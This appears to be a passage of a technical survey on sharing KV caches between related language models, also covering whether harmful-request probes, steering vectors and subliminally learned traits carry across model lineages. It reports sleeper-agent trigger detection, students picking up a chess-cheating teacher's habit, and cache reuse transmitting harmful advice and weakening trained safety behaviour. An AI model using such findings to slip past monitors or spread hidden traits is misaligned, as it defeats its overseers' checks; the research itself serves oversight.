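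Khare reports that blending let Qwen3-4B outscore Qwen3-8B on all four tests, by up to 1.6 percentage points, but those figures use the *θ* that worked best on the test questions themselves. Khare also tried every value on 1,000 separate training questions from each of two tests. The best values there, 0.7 for ARC-Challenge and 0.4 for OpenBookQA, give 91.2% and 84.4% on the test questions, compared with 91.2% and 85.0% for Qwen3-8B alone. The advantage over the larger model therefore disappears when an operator has to choose *θ* in advance, but most of the improvement over Qwen3-4B alone (87.0% and 78.0%) remains.

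Blending also can't replace sending a message, because the receiver has to read the whole prompt to produce its own half of the blend. When Qwen3-4B sent to Qwen3-8B, a one-sentence written hint worked better than the best blend on all four tests. But blending was faster with Qwen3-8B as the sender, where the first token of the answer came after 0.12 seconds, compared with 1.47 seconds with a hint.

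### Why Qwen3-4B can use the larger model's cache

The two models would be expected to share coordinates if one had started from the other's weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) does not mention this kind of initialization in its account of the models' architecture and pretraining. According to the report, Alibaba trained all Qwen3 models on the same 36 trillion tokens, in the same three stages and with the same tokenizer. It also trained the smaller models, from 0.6B to 14B, on the outputs of larger ones.

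None of this explains why one pair works and the other fails, since Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B also had the same data, tokenizer and kind of teacher. The three small models that Dery and colleagues trained from different random seeds shared their data too, but did not develop a common coordinate system. The architecture does not distinguish the pairs either, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B match in their numbers of query heads and key-value heads, and so do Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B.

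The cause is unknown. Alibaba may have started one of the two models from a trimmed or enlarged copy of the other without reporting it, or some feature of training at these sizes may have led both to similar internal coordinates. Researchers could narrow this down by repeating the cache exchange with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. If those models could also use each other's caches, the cause would have to be in pretraining and not in the later distillation from larger models.

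### What a translator recovers between sizes

Most pairs of sizes need a translator. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, fitted one that uses only matrix multiplication. For each head in the receiver, they took the sender's keys from several layers, placed them side by side in a matrix *X* and estimated the receiver's keys as

*K̂* = *XW* + *b*

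*W* and *b* minimise the squared error on 500 web texts, with a small penalty for large weights. The values were fitted in the same way. One layer of Qwen3-14B predicted 56% of the variation in the keys in a layer of Qwen3-32B and 32% of the variation in its values. Eight layers together predicted 79% and 65%.

The translated caches worked much better for some pairs than for others. The middle column below shows the average score on five tests, minus the score expected from guessing. The last column shows the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the receiver has to write out its working.

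| Sender and receiver | Share of accuracy kept, five tests | Share kept on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 81% | 69% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | 66% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 63% | 18% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 15% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 11% | 2% |

A brand name is therefore a poor guide to whether a simple translator will work. Performance also depends on the direction of translation. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the Llama translator kept 94% of the receiver's raw score from small to large but only 37% from large to small. Khare found the opposite pattern for unmodified caches from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so neither direction is always easier.

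The relation between two models can also be too complicated for a linear map. When Heo and colleagues replaced the matrices with small neural networks, Ministral 3 14B kept 96% of its HellaSwag score with the 8B model's cache, up from 59%. Such networks can also connect unrelated models. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026), Lee, Song and colleagues trained translators between Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models and kept 95% of the receivers' average accuracy on question-answering tests. Developers can therefore exchange caches between models without a common base, but having one can spare them from building a translator for the pair.

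A translator between siblings may do more harm than good. Tao and colleagues fitted one like Heo's between the preview and July versions of V4-Flash. It raised the share of records found from 31.3% to 40.1% at 32,000 tokens but lowered it from 65.1% to 59.4% at 16,000. A translator between the two versions of V4.1-Flash lowered the share at 512,000 tokens from 61.5% to 40.1%. The siblings' coordinates were apparently so close that the translator's own errors often outweighed its corrections.

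### Changes that can break direct exchange

A dash in the table marks a change whose separate effect on direct exchange Tao, Khare, Heo, Shi and their colleagues did not measure.

| Change | Effect on the cache | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Same shape, shifted numbers | From a small gain (GLM-5.3) to a fall from 55.2% to 13.0% (Qwen3-30B-A3B), with lists of 32,000 tokens |
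| Long continued pretraining | Same shape, probably a larger shift | — |
| New position encoding | Keys rotated by different angles | Fall from 78.1% to 25.8% on MMLU when a translator left out the rotation |
| New tokenizer | Entries stand for different pieces of text | — |
| Pruning | Fewer layers or heads, if the developer removes whole ones | — |
| Added layers | Layer numbers no longer correspond | — |
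| Merge with several parents | Depends on whether the parents share a base | — |
| New pretraining run | New coordinates | F1 lower by 0.165 to 0.214 |

Lengthy continued pretraining probably reduces compatibility gradually. Lee, Eo and colleagues used a score to warn of failed merges, and it grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. If caches behave the same way, there may be no sharp point at which exchange stops working, and the learning rate could matter as much as the number of tokens.

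A change in position encoding can ruin an otherwise compatible cache. Alibaba raised the base frequency of Qwen3's rotary position embedding from 10,000 to 1,000,000 in the last stage of pretraining. For a pair of numbers halfway along a key, this reduces the rotation from 0.01 to 0.001 radians per token, so by the thousandth token the pair has turned 1 radian instead of 10.

Heo and colleagues measured an extreme version of this mismatch by leaving the translated keys unrotated. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to about chance, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.0% to 4.2%. HellaSwag fell only from 80.7% to 75.4%, so an operator who checked only that benchmark might have missed the fault. If both models' settings are known, software can reverse the sender's rotation exactly and apply the receiver's, but this cannot undo weight changes caused by training with the new setting.

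With a new tokenizer, one model might store a word as two entries and the other as three, so CacheFuse would have no matching entries to average. In KVComm, the receiver only attends to the sender's entries, so the two models' token boundaries don't have to match. This kind of exchange might still work after a tokenizer change if the models' weights were still similar.

A developer who removes or adds layers needs a record of which old layers correspond to which new ones. If layers 10 to 13 are removed from a model, the old layer 14 becomes the new layer 10, and software that matches layers by number will send most of the cache to the wrong layers. Even with the right numbering, the remaining layers may have adapted to the removal during later training.

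Merging models trained from the same base preserves their shape and, if the merged model works well, probably their internal coordinates too. The merged model may then be able to use caches from all its parents. Parents from separate pretraining runs have no common coordinates to preserve, so sharing a parent with a merged model is weak evidence of compatibility with it unless that parent's base supplied most of the weights.

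The evidence that compatibility weakens is clearest for a new pretraining run. Shi, Zheng and Lou found losses when Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's cache, and the existing repairs they tested mostly did not help. With LegoLink, which recomputes the first two tokens of each passage, F1 was 0.224 to 0.309 lower than with LegoLink on the receiver's own cache. This was a larger drop than without any repair.

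### Which new versions start a new lineage

Qwen3 is a new lineage, not a further-trained Qwen2.5. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, every Qwen3 model had a first pretraining stage of more than 30 trillion tokens. Alibaba also removed the constants that earlier Qwen models added to their queries, keys and values, and introduced QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before the model compares them. A Qwen2.5 key would therefore be in the wrong form for a Qwen3 query even if the two models' key-value caches had the same shape.

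Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to extract text from documents and write trillions of tokens of training material for their successor. This is closer to distillation than to continued training from the older models' weights, because the text does not carry over their internal coordinates.

The tokenizer also changed, according to *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026), though probably not by much. After the study removed all training examples longer than 8,192 tokens, 79,535 remained with either tokenizer.

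Later releases under the Qwen3 name need to be checked individually for compatibility. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 are siblings, but Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B belongs to another lineage. NVIDIA's *AI Models by qwen* describes Qwen3-Next as using hybrid attention, which combines ordinary attention with another mechanism, so its cache would not fit a standard Qwen3 model. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B could use caches from earlier Qwen releases with mostly small changes in accuracy. This suggests a common base but doesn't prove one, since Qwen3-4B can use Qwen3-8B's cache even though they have no known common ancestor.

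A new Llama version likewise starts a new lineage only if Meta pretrained a new base for it. The tests by Shi, Zheng and Lou and by Heo and colleagues stayed within Llama 3.1, so they don't show whether a cache from one Llama generation would work with the next.

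## Monitoring tools and behavioural traits that carry across a lineage

Models with the same base can often share other internals besides stored documents. A probe or steering vector made for one model may work in another, and a model trained on the output of another model with the same base can pick up preferences that appear nowhere in the text. If these effects depend on shared coordinates, they should be strong within a lineage and weak outside it.

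### Probes for harmful requests

An auditor can use a few hundred labelled prompts to train a probe that recognises harmful requests, and would like to reuse the probe when a developer releases a new derivative. In October 2026, Tsatsos tested this on four base models, each with two derivatives: DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the base developer's own chat model.

The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. One safe request asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. For each prompt, Tsatsos averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens at one layer and rescaled the average to get *x*. Tsatsos then fitted a classifier that computes a score, *w* · *x* + *b*, where a score above 0 means "unsafe", and used the same *w*, *b* and rescaling on the derivatives.

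The table gives the probe's AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. The angles measure how far the safety direction rotated in each derivative. This direction runs from the average hidden state of the safe prompts to that of the unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on the base | Change on distilled model | Change on chat model | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, chat |
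|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 35° | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 35° | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 31° | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 31° | 17° |

The probes worked about as well on the derivatives as on the bases, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in their performance. During distillation, the safety direction rotated about as much as directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

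A probe can still read a direction that has rotated, because it measures only how far a hidden state lies along the probe's own direction. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, with their centres a distance *D* apart. If the line between the centres turns by an angle *θ*, their separation along the probe's direction becomes *D* cos *θ*, while the spread stays the same. At 35° the cosine is 0.82, so the probe keeps 82% of the separation.

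The effect on AUC is smaller still. If *d* is the separation divided by the spread, then AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe trained directly on DeepSeek's distilled Llama model reached an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a *d* of about 2.09. Multiplying *d* by 0.82 gives 1.71, which predicts an AUC of 0.886 for the base model's probe. That probe reached 0.897. On all four distilled models, the base model's probe kept more separation than the angle predicts, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score. The two classes were also slightly easier to separate in the distilled models than in their bases, which made up for some of the loss.

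Tsatsos moved probes only from a base to its derivatives. Two siblings, meaning derivatives of the same base, may be further apart than a base and its derivative. If the safety direction rotated in unrelated ways in the two derivatives of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine between their safety directions would be about 0.82 × 0.83 = 0.68, an angle of 47°. By the same formula, that would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.81. An auditor who monitors several siblings would therefore probably do better with a probe trained on their common base than with one trained on a sibling.

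Reuse between unrelated bases looks much less promising. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Tsatsos notes that the directions the researchers used to detect the trigger worked across sleeper agents with the same base but not across different bases.

A second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, showed the limits of the probes themselves. Its safe prompts sound harmful, and other people wrote them by a different method. The AUC on the base models was only 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a classifier that used only the characters in the prompt. Moving the probes to the derivatives again changed the AUC little, by −0.015 to +0.053. Reusing the probes was therefore less of a problem than their having partly learned to recognise alarming language.

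At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. This increase does not show up in AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same while more prompts cross the threshold. Setting the threshold on XSTest did not solve the problem either, since a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. An operator can reuse a probe's direction within a lineage but should set its threshold again for each model and each kind of prompt.

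### Steering vectors

Steering vectors are a stricter test of shared coordinates than probes, since the receiving model has to respond correctly to a direction that it did not produce. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and left the model's own weights unchanged. They then moved the whole set of vectors from one model, the donor, to another of the same size. They defined the normalised gain as

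(score with the donor's vectors − score without vectors) / (score with the model's own vectors − score without vectors)

A gain of 1 means that the donor's vectors helped as much as the model's own. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Receiving model | Base model's vectors | Chat model's vectors | Mathematics model's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
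| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B mathematics | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1.00 | 0.28 | — |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 0.74 | 1.00 | — |

Most transfers helped, and in all three groups the base model's vectors worked better in the chat model than the chat model's vectors did in the base model. The one negative result, −0.34, is a drop of only about one percentage point, because the 7B chat model's own vectors raised its score only from 35.8% to 38.9%.

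The Llama result is less convincing. The chat model's gain of 0.74 was a rise from 3.3% to 17.0%, but the researchers used a prompt format designed for the base model. With another format, the chat model scored 11.8% without vectors, 11.7% with the base model's vectors, and 26.1% with its own. The borrowed vectors may mainly have helped the model cope with an unfamiliar format.

Some of the Qwen gains may have a similarly simple cause. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made answers begin with "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt instead produced about three quarters of the vector's improvement. Higher scores after a transfer are therefore good evidence that the vectors help the receiving model, but weaker evidence that the two models reason about mathematics in the same way.

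### Subliminal learning

Behaviour can also pass between models through ordinary text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. In one experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The student then named owls much more often when asked for its favourite animal.

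More complicated traits can spread this way too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students with the same base learned only from the teacher's number predictions, yet they answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another experiment, students that learned from the numbers of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

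Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. Suppose both start from *θ*<sub>0</sub>, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the slope of the model's outputs with respect to its weights for some unrelated prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one gradient step of size *η* towards the teacher's output, its weights change by

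Δ<sub>student</sub> = *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ

The dot product of the two weight changes is

Δ · Δ<sub>student</sub> = *η*|*J*Δ|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction, whatever the prompt is about. For example, if a model has two weights, the trait changed them by (1, 2), and the output for a number prompt has slopes (3, −1), then the teacher's output rises by 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. With a step size of 0.1, imitating it changes the student's weights by (0.3, −0.1). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the student's change with (1, 2) is still positive, at 0.1.

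The argument requires the same *J* for both models, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) notes is true exactly when they start from the same weights. A student with different weights has different slopes, so imitating the teacher's numbers could move it in any direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also points out that the result covers only the student's first step and doesn't guarantee that a long training run stays on course, especially if the teacher has moved far from the common start.

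Experiments suggest that the signal depends on arbitrary details of the weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The student's preference grew 1.9 times as much as without noise in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as much in a Llama model. If the numbers carried a meaningful hint about the animal, noise should have weakened the effect.

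Subliminal learning may be closely related to steering. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's hidden states in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The directions also helped predict number sequences across two OLMo 3 models, Instruct and Think. They were unreliable between OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5, and OLMo's directions made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

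A single direction doesn't explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues used unrelated text to teach a student model to imitate a small random neural network. A steering vector trained directly on the task matched the student on familiar kinds of input but did much worse on inputs that fell between the training values.

The acquired trait can also affect software that reads the student's hidden states. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) replaced an image generator's original text encoder with a student model. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often. When models exchange internal states directly, the receiver might pick up the sender's preferences in a similar way.

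### How much ancestry matters for subliminal learning

Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait without sharing its ancestry, though shared ancestry made a very large difference in one family. They used small research models from two families, Pythia (160 million parameters) and OLMo (1 billion). The students trained on number sequences generated by teachers that favoured a particular animal. The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names that animal, compared with a control trained on an unbiased model's numbers. A run counts as successful if the student's probability is higher than every control's.

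| What teacher and student share | Pythia, successful runs | Pythia, median gain in those runs | OLMo, successful runs | OLMo, median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained checkpoint | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Random starting weights, but not the data | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| The data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
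| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Different "data" means the same text in another order for Pythia and a different collection of text for OLMo. Only pairs in the top row are siblings. Pairs in the second row started from the same random weights but were pretrained separately, which cut the Pythia gain from 35.3 points to 6.0. In OLMo, sharing only the random starting weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing. The trained base therefore seems to matter most. The medians also understate its importance because they leave out unsuccessful runs, which were much more common among unrelated pairs.

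Dubiński and colleagues, by contrast, found no transfer between different bases. They trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. Training on these answers improved a student with the same base from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting, and to 59.8% when the researchers restricted both models' adapters to the attention layers. A student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.5%, about the same as a control's 9.3%. Direct training on letter counting raised the Nemotron model to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

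The two results are compatible because the experiments could detect effects of very different sizes. Tang and colleagues compared thousands of runs and measured the probability of a single word, which can detect a rise of less than one point. Dubiński and colleagues counted exact answers to 3,300 questions for one pair of unrelated bases. Sampling error alone is about half a point for each score, so a gain of 0.8 points could easily have gone unnoticed. A student may also need more information to learn a skill such as counting letters than to favour a word it already knows.

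The signal may also have differed between Pythia and OLMo. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, students with the same base as their teacher still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Models trained on similar text may learn some of the same accidental associations between numbers and animals, which would let a little of the preference pass between different bases.

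Ancestry mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. Siblings had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But these probabilities cover every token in the vocabulary, including those for animal names. When the test used only the teacher's ten likeliest tokens, removing animal names sharply reduced the effect, even between copies of the same model. The probabilities of the animal names therefore carried part of the preference, and a student could learn that part without sharing the teacher's internal representations.

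The training method also affects how strongly siblings influence each other. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a student model trained on about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning could also produce the effect, but needed far more data. Most Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face are adapters, so developers who train one on another Qwen derivative's output may be using a method that favours hidden transfer.

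When training text comes from another model, that model's base is therefore worth recording. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models distilled from it have different bases, so hidden traits should pass from R1 to those models only weakly, although they can still learn anything R1's text expresses openly. Hidden traits are a greater concern when a developer trains one derivative of Qwen2.5-7B on another's answers, because the two share a base, and removing suspicious words from the data may not be enough to prevent the transfer.

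### Learned behaviour in a reused cache

A model can also pick up another model's learned habits by reusing its cache, without any training. *KV-Cache Patching*, by Loos and Eberle, shows that this works mainly for behaviour the receiving model is already capable of, such as answering in German or refusing requests. Harmful tendencies can transfer too. A Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 7.2% of the time. The base model never did so on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer.

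The base model mostly did not gain the fine-tuned model's new skills when it used that model's cache. It still could not convert shipping records into a special format or translate sentences into a formal notation, and the cache helped only partly with writing out the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words. Fine-tuned models mostly kept these skills when they used the base's cache for the prompt, but they often lost the two formatting skills when the base's cache also replaced their own entries for the answer they were writing.

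This division makes sense if the cache works somewhat like a steering vector. The base model can already write German, so altered keys and values only have to prompt it to do so, but it needs the new weights at each token to produce an unfamiliar format. A model that receives a specialist's cache would therefore not become a specialist itself.

A few cache entries account for much of the behavioural change. Loos and Eberle replaced the cache one token at a time and found that behaviour shifted suddenly at the system prompt and at the formatting tokens that mark conversation turns. The last token of the prompt was especially important for broader tendencies such as giving harmful advice. These tokens were the same in every training example, which may be why fine-tuning tied the new behaviour to them.

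Reusing a base model's cache can weaken the safety behaviour a developer has trained into a derivative, because much learned behaviour depends on the cache.

Stronger training can help a derivative keep its trained habits when it uses its base's cache, even though such training tends to move the model's coordinates further from the base's. A Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned at the standard learning rate to answer in German stopped doing so when given the base's cache. Models trained at ten and twenty times that rate still answered in German 64% and 86% of the time, respectively. Full fine-tuning also made conventions more durable than LoRA did at the same learning rate.

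## How a shared base compares with a designed standard for communication between agents

Two agents whose models share a base can often exchange caches, even though their developers never agreed on a format. A designed standard usually comes with a written specification, rules for new versions, conformance tests, and an organisation that maintains them. It also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Popular bases are widely adopted, but they lack most of the other features of a designed standard.

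### What a standard provides

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled markets in which a product is worth more to each user when other people use it too. Telephones are a direct case, since every new subscriber is another person to call. Personal computers are an indirect one, since more owners attract more software. In the model, a buyer gains

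*r* + *v*(*y*) − *p*

where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer by itself, *v*(*y*) is the value of a network with an expected size of *y*, and *p* is the price. Buyers act on the size they expect, so a product can become dominant because everyone expects it to.

Open weights cost nothing to download, so a developer who chooses a base mainly compares *r* and *v*(*y*). According to Katz and Shapiro, the size of a network depends on which products work together. Much of the fine-tuning software and many of the guides written for one Qwen model also work for others, so the network for indirect benefits is close to the whole family, and developers have had good reasons to choose Qwen for its tools. The network for direct exchange is much smaller because it covers only a single lineage. Two Qwen derivatives picked at random have only about a one-in-ten chance of belonging to the same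 lineage, so developers have had hardly any reason to choose Qwen for its cache.

A specification for cache exchange would fix the order of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the position encoding and the tokenizer. A model's configuration and tokenizer files already cover most of this, but the meaning of the cached values depends on the weights. In practice, the base checkpoint therefore serves as the specification, much as a program can for an undocumented file format. The checkpoint is exact, but it sets no limit on how far a derivative may drift from it, so a developer who fine-tunes at a high learning rate may ruin the exchange without breaking any rule. Version numbers don't help, because they don't show which releases share a base.

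KVShareArena, the benchmark by Shi, Zheng and Lou, is the nearest thing to a conformity test. It uses public checkpoints and question sets, so a company would have to run it on its own private derivatives. Somebody would also have to choose a pass mark, which could be DroidSpeak's rule of keeping the receiver within 5% of its own score.

Nobody maintains compatibility within a lineage. Economists call a standard sponsored if a company or group has an interest in promoting it, and unsponsored if none does. Alibaba promotes its Qwen models but has no obligation to keep their caches exchangeable, so the models are sponsored but their cache format is not.

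*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways to reach compatibility: decentralised adoption, negotiation in a standards organisation, following a leader, and using converters. Shared bases combine decentralised adoption with following a leader, since each developer makes its own choice, but only from the models that Alibaba, Meta and a few others release. Sharing a base avoids years of negotiation but leaves users dependent on the leader's plans.

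### When the owner of a base changes course

Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility with rivals, even where it would benefit society, and that firms with small networks tend to favour it. Open weights make it harder for the owner of a model to block compatibility. Alibaba cannot stop two companies from building on the same Qwen checkpoint and exchanging caches. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, it cannot withdraw permission for a version it has already released, but it can choose whether to release the next version and on what terms.

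Alibaba has changed its models and its release policy. Qwen3 started new lineages, so there was no reason to expect Qwen2.5 caches to work in its models. Existing Qwen2.5 derivatives could still exchange caches with each other, but developers who moved to Qwen3 left that network. Alibaba has so far released the weights of a small Qwen4 model but not the flagship's. Developers can form a new lineage around the small model, but the flagship will not be part of any lineage outside Alibaba. If developers now expect Alibaba to keep more of its models closed, they will also expect a smaller network, even before anything else changes.

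Developers kept building on Llama even while Meta released few models, which shows that a lineage can outlast its owner's interest in it. Meta's switch to Apache 2.0 for Muse-Glimmer-30B makes the new model easier to adopt, but it doesn't help agents that exchange Llama caches unless Meta built the new model from Llama's weights.

A standards body would normally plan such a transition. The owner of a base could do something similar by publishing a translator from each old base to its successor. The owner is best placed to do this because it has both models before anyone else.

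### Building compatibility into fine-tuning

Developers can also guarantee a common cache by deciding before fine-tuning which weights will compute it. Usually, the unchanged base computes the cache, and developers fine-tune only the parts that read it.

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, developed an adapter at IBM that switches on partway through a text. If it switches on at token *t*, the key for token *i* is

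*k*<sub>i</sub> = *W*<sub>K</sub>*h*<sub>i</sub> for *i* < *t*

*k*<sub>i</sub> = (*W*<sub>K</sub> + Δ<sub>K</sub>)*h*<sub>i</sub> for *i* ≥ *t*

Queries and values work the same way. Everything before token *t* is identical for the base and for every such adapter, so one adapter can check an answer for accuracy and another can rate its certainty, both using the base's cache. In one such test, the adapters ran up to 35 times faster than ordinary LoRA adapters, which must reprocess the whole text. But an adapter's own output passes through the altered weights, so another model that needs it must read it as text. Activated adapters also sometimes need a higher rank (thicker matrices *A* and *B*), perhaps because they cannot change how the model represents the earlier text.

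ICaRus removes the limit on output by running two versions of the model for each new token. The unchanged base computes the token's key and value, and the fine-tuned version reads the cache and chooses the next token. This doubles the arithmetic, but fetching data from memory is normally the slow part, and the processor fetches little more because both versions use mostly the same weights and the same cache. In *ICaRus*, Woo, Kil and colleagues (2026) tested eight specialised models on shared prompts. The 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, was up to 11.1 times shorter than with a separate cache for each model.

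A different design allows full fine-tuning. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefillShare*, let the unchanged base read the prompt and a fine-tuned model write the answer. When they tried this with a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, its accuracy on school mathematics collapsed as the base's share of the cache approached 100%. They then trained the answering model on the base's caches from the start, by minimising

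−Σ<sub>t</sub> log *P*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub><t</sub>, *C*<sub>base</sub>; *θ*)

where *y*<sub>t</sub> is the next token of the correct answer, *C*<sub>base</sub> is the base's cache of the prompt, and *θ* stands for the only weights that training changes. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way scored 71.4% on the mathematics test, against 71.3% for ordinary full fine-tuning and 25.9% for the base. Extensive fine-tuning is therefore compatible with a common cache, provided that the model learns to read that cache during training. *SUN* (2026) reverses the arrangement and fine-tunes the models that read the prompt, so that one unchanged model can write all the answers.

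Existing LoRA adapters have no such training, but *LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) shares most of their caches. With an adapter, a cached value is *v* = *Wh* + *B*(*Ah*), where *h* is the layer's input, *Wh* uses the base's weights and *Ah* is a short vector. Jeon, Ha and Kim trained three adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for planning, acting and reviewing, and gave them the same text. Between adapters, the *Wh* parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, and the adapter parts only 0.05. LRAgent therefore stores *Wh* once for all agents and a separate *Ah* for each. For *N* agents, this cuts the memory required to roughly 1/*N* + *r*/*d* of the original, where *r* is the length of *Ah* and *d* the length of *v*. With three agents, *r* = 8 and *d* = 1,024, that is 34%. Unlike with activated adapters, the sharing is approximate, because *h* differs slightly between agents.

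*LiveLoRA* (2026) partly addresses the problem of versions. It keeps matrix *A* the same through successive updates of one adapter, which lets a running session convert its stored cache exactly to the newest version.

In ICaRus and PrefillShare, the base checkpoint is a proper specification, because a valid cache is whatever that checkpoint computes from the text. Anyone with the base can check a cache by recomputing it. Two companies could adopt such a scheme by agreeing on a checkpoint and a training rule, without sharing their fine-tuned weights. So far, these methods are designed for a single operator that trains and runs all the models. Most existing derivatives would also be incompatible, because ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model computes its keys and values.

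### Translators and how many a network needs

Translators are the language-model version of the converters that Farrell and Simcoe describe. In Cache-to-Cache, by Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, both models read the same question, and a trained network called a fuser computes a correction to the receiver's cache at each layer:

*C*<sub>new</sub> = *C*<sub>r</sub> + *F*(*C*<sub>r</sub>, *C*<sub>s</sub>)

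Here *C*<sub>r</sub> and *C*<sub>s</sub> are the receiver's and sender's caches, and *F* is the fuser. If the models have different tokenizers, the software matches each of the receiver's tokens to the sender's token that covers most of the same characters. It pairs the last layers of the two models first and works backwards. The receiver adds to its own cache instead of replacing it, which better protects it from a bad translation.

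Exchanging caches was about 3% to 5% more accurate on average than exchanging written messages, and it was faster. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, answering a question took 0.45 seconds with caches and 1.6 seconds with text, of which the sender spent 1.3 seconds writing an 80-token message.

The fuser for that small pair takes up 956 megabytes. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, compressed the sender's and receiver's keys and values together into a short vector before translating them. Their 13-megabyte translator averaged 31.3% accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, against 29.1% for the original fuser and 23.6% for the receiver alone.

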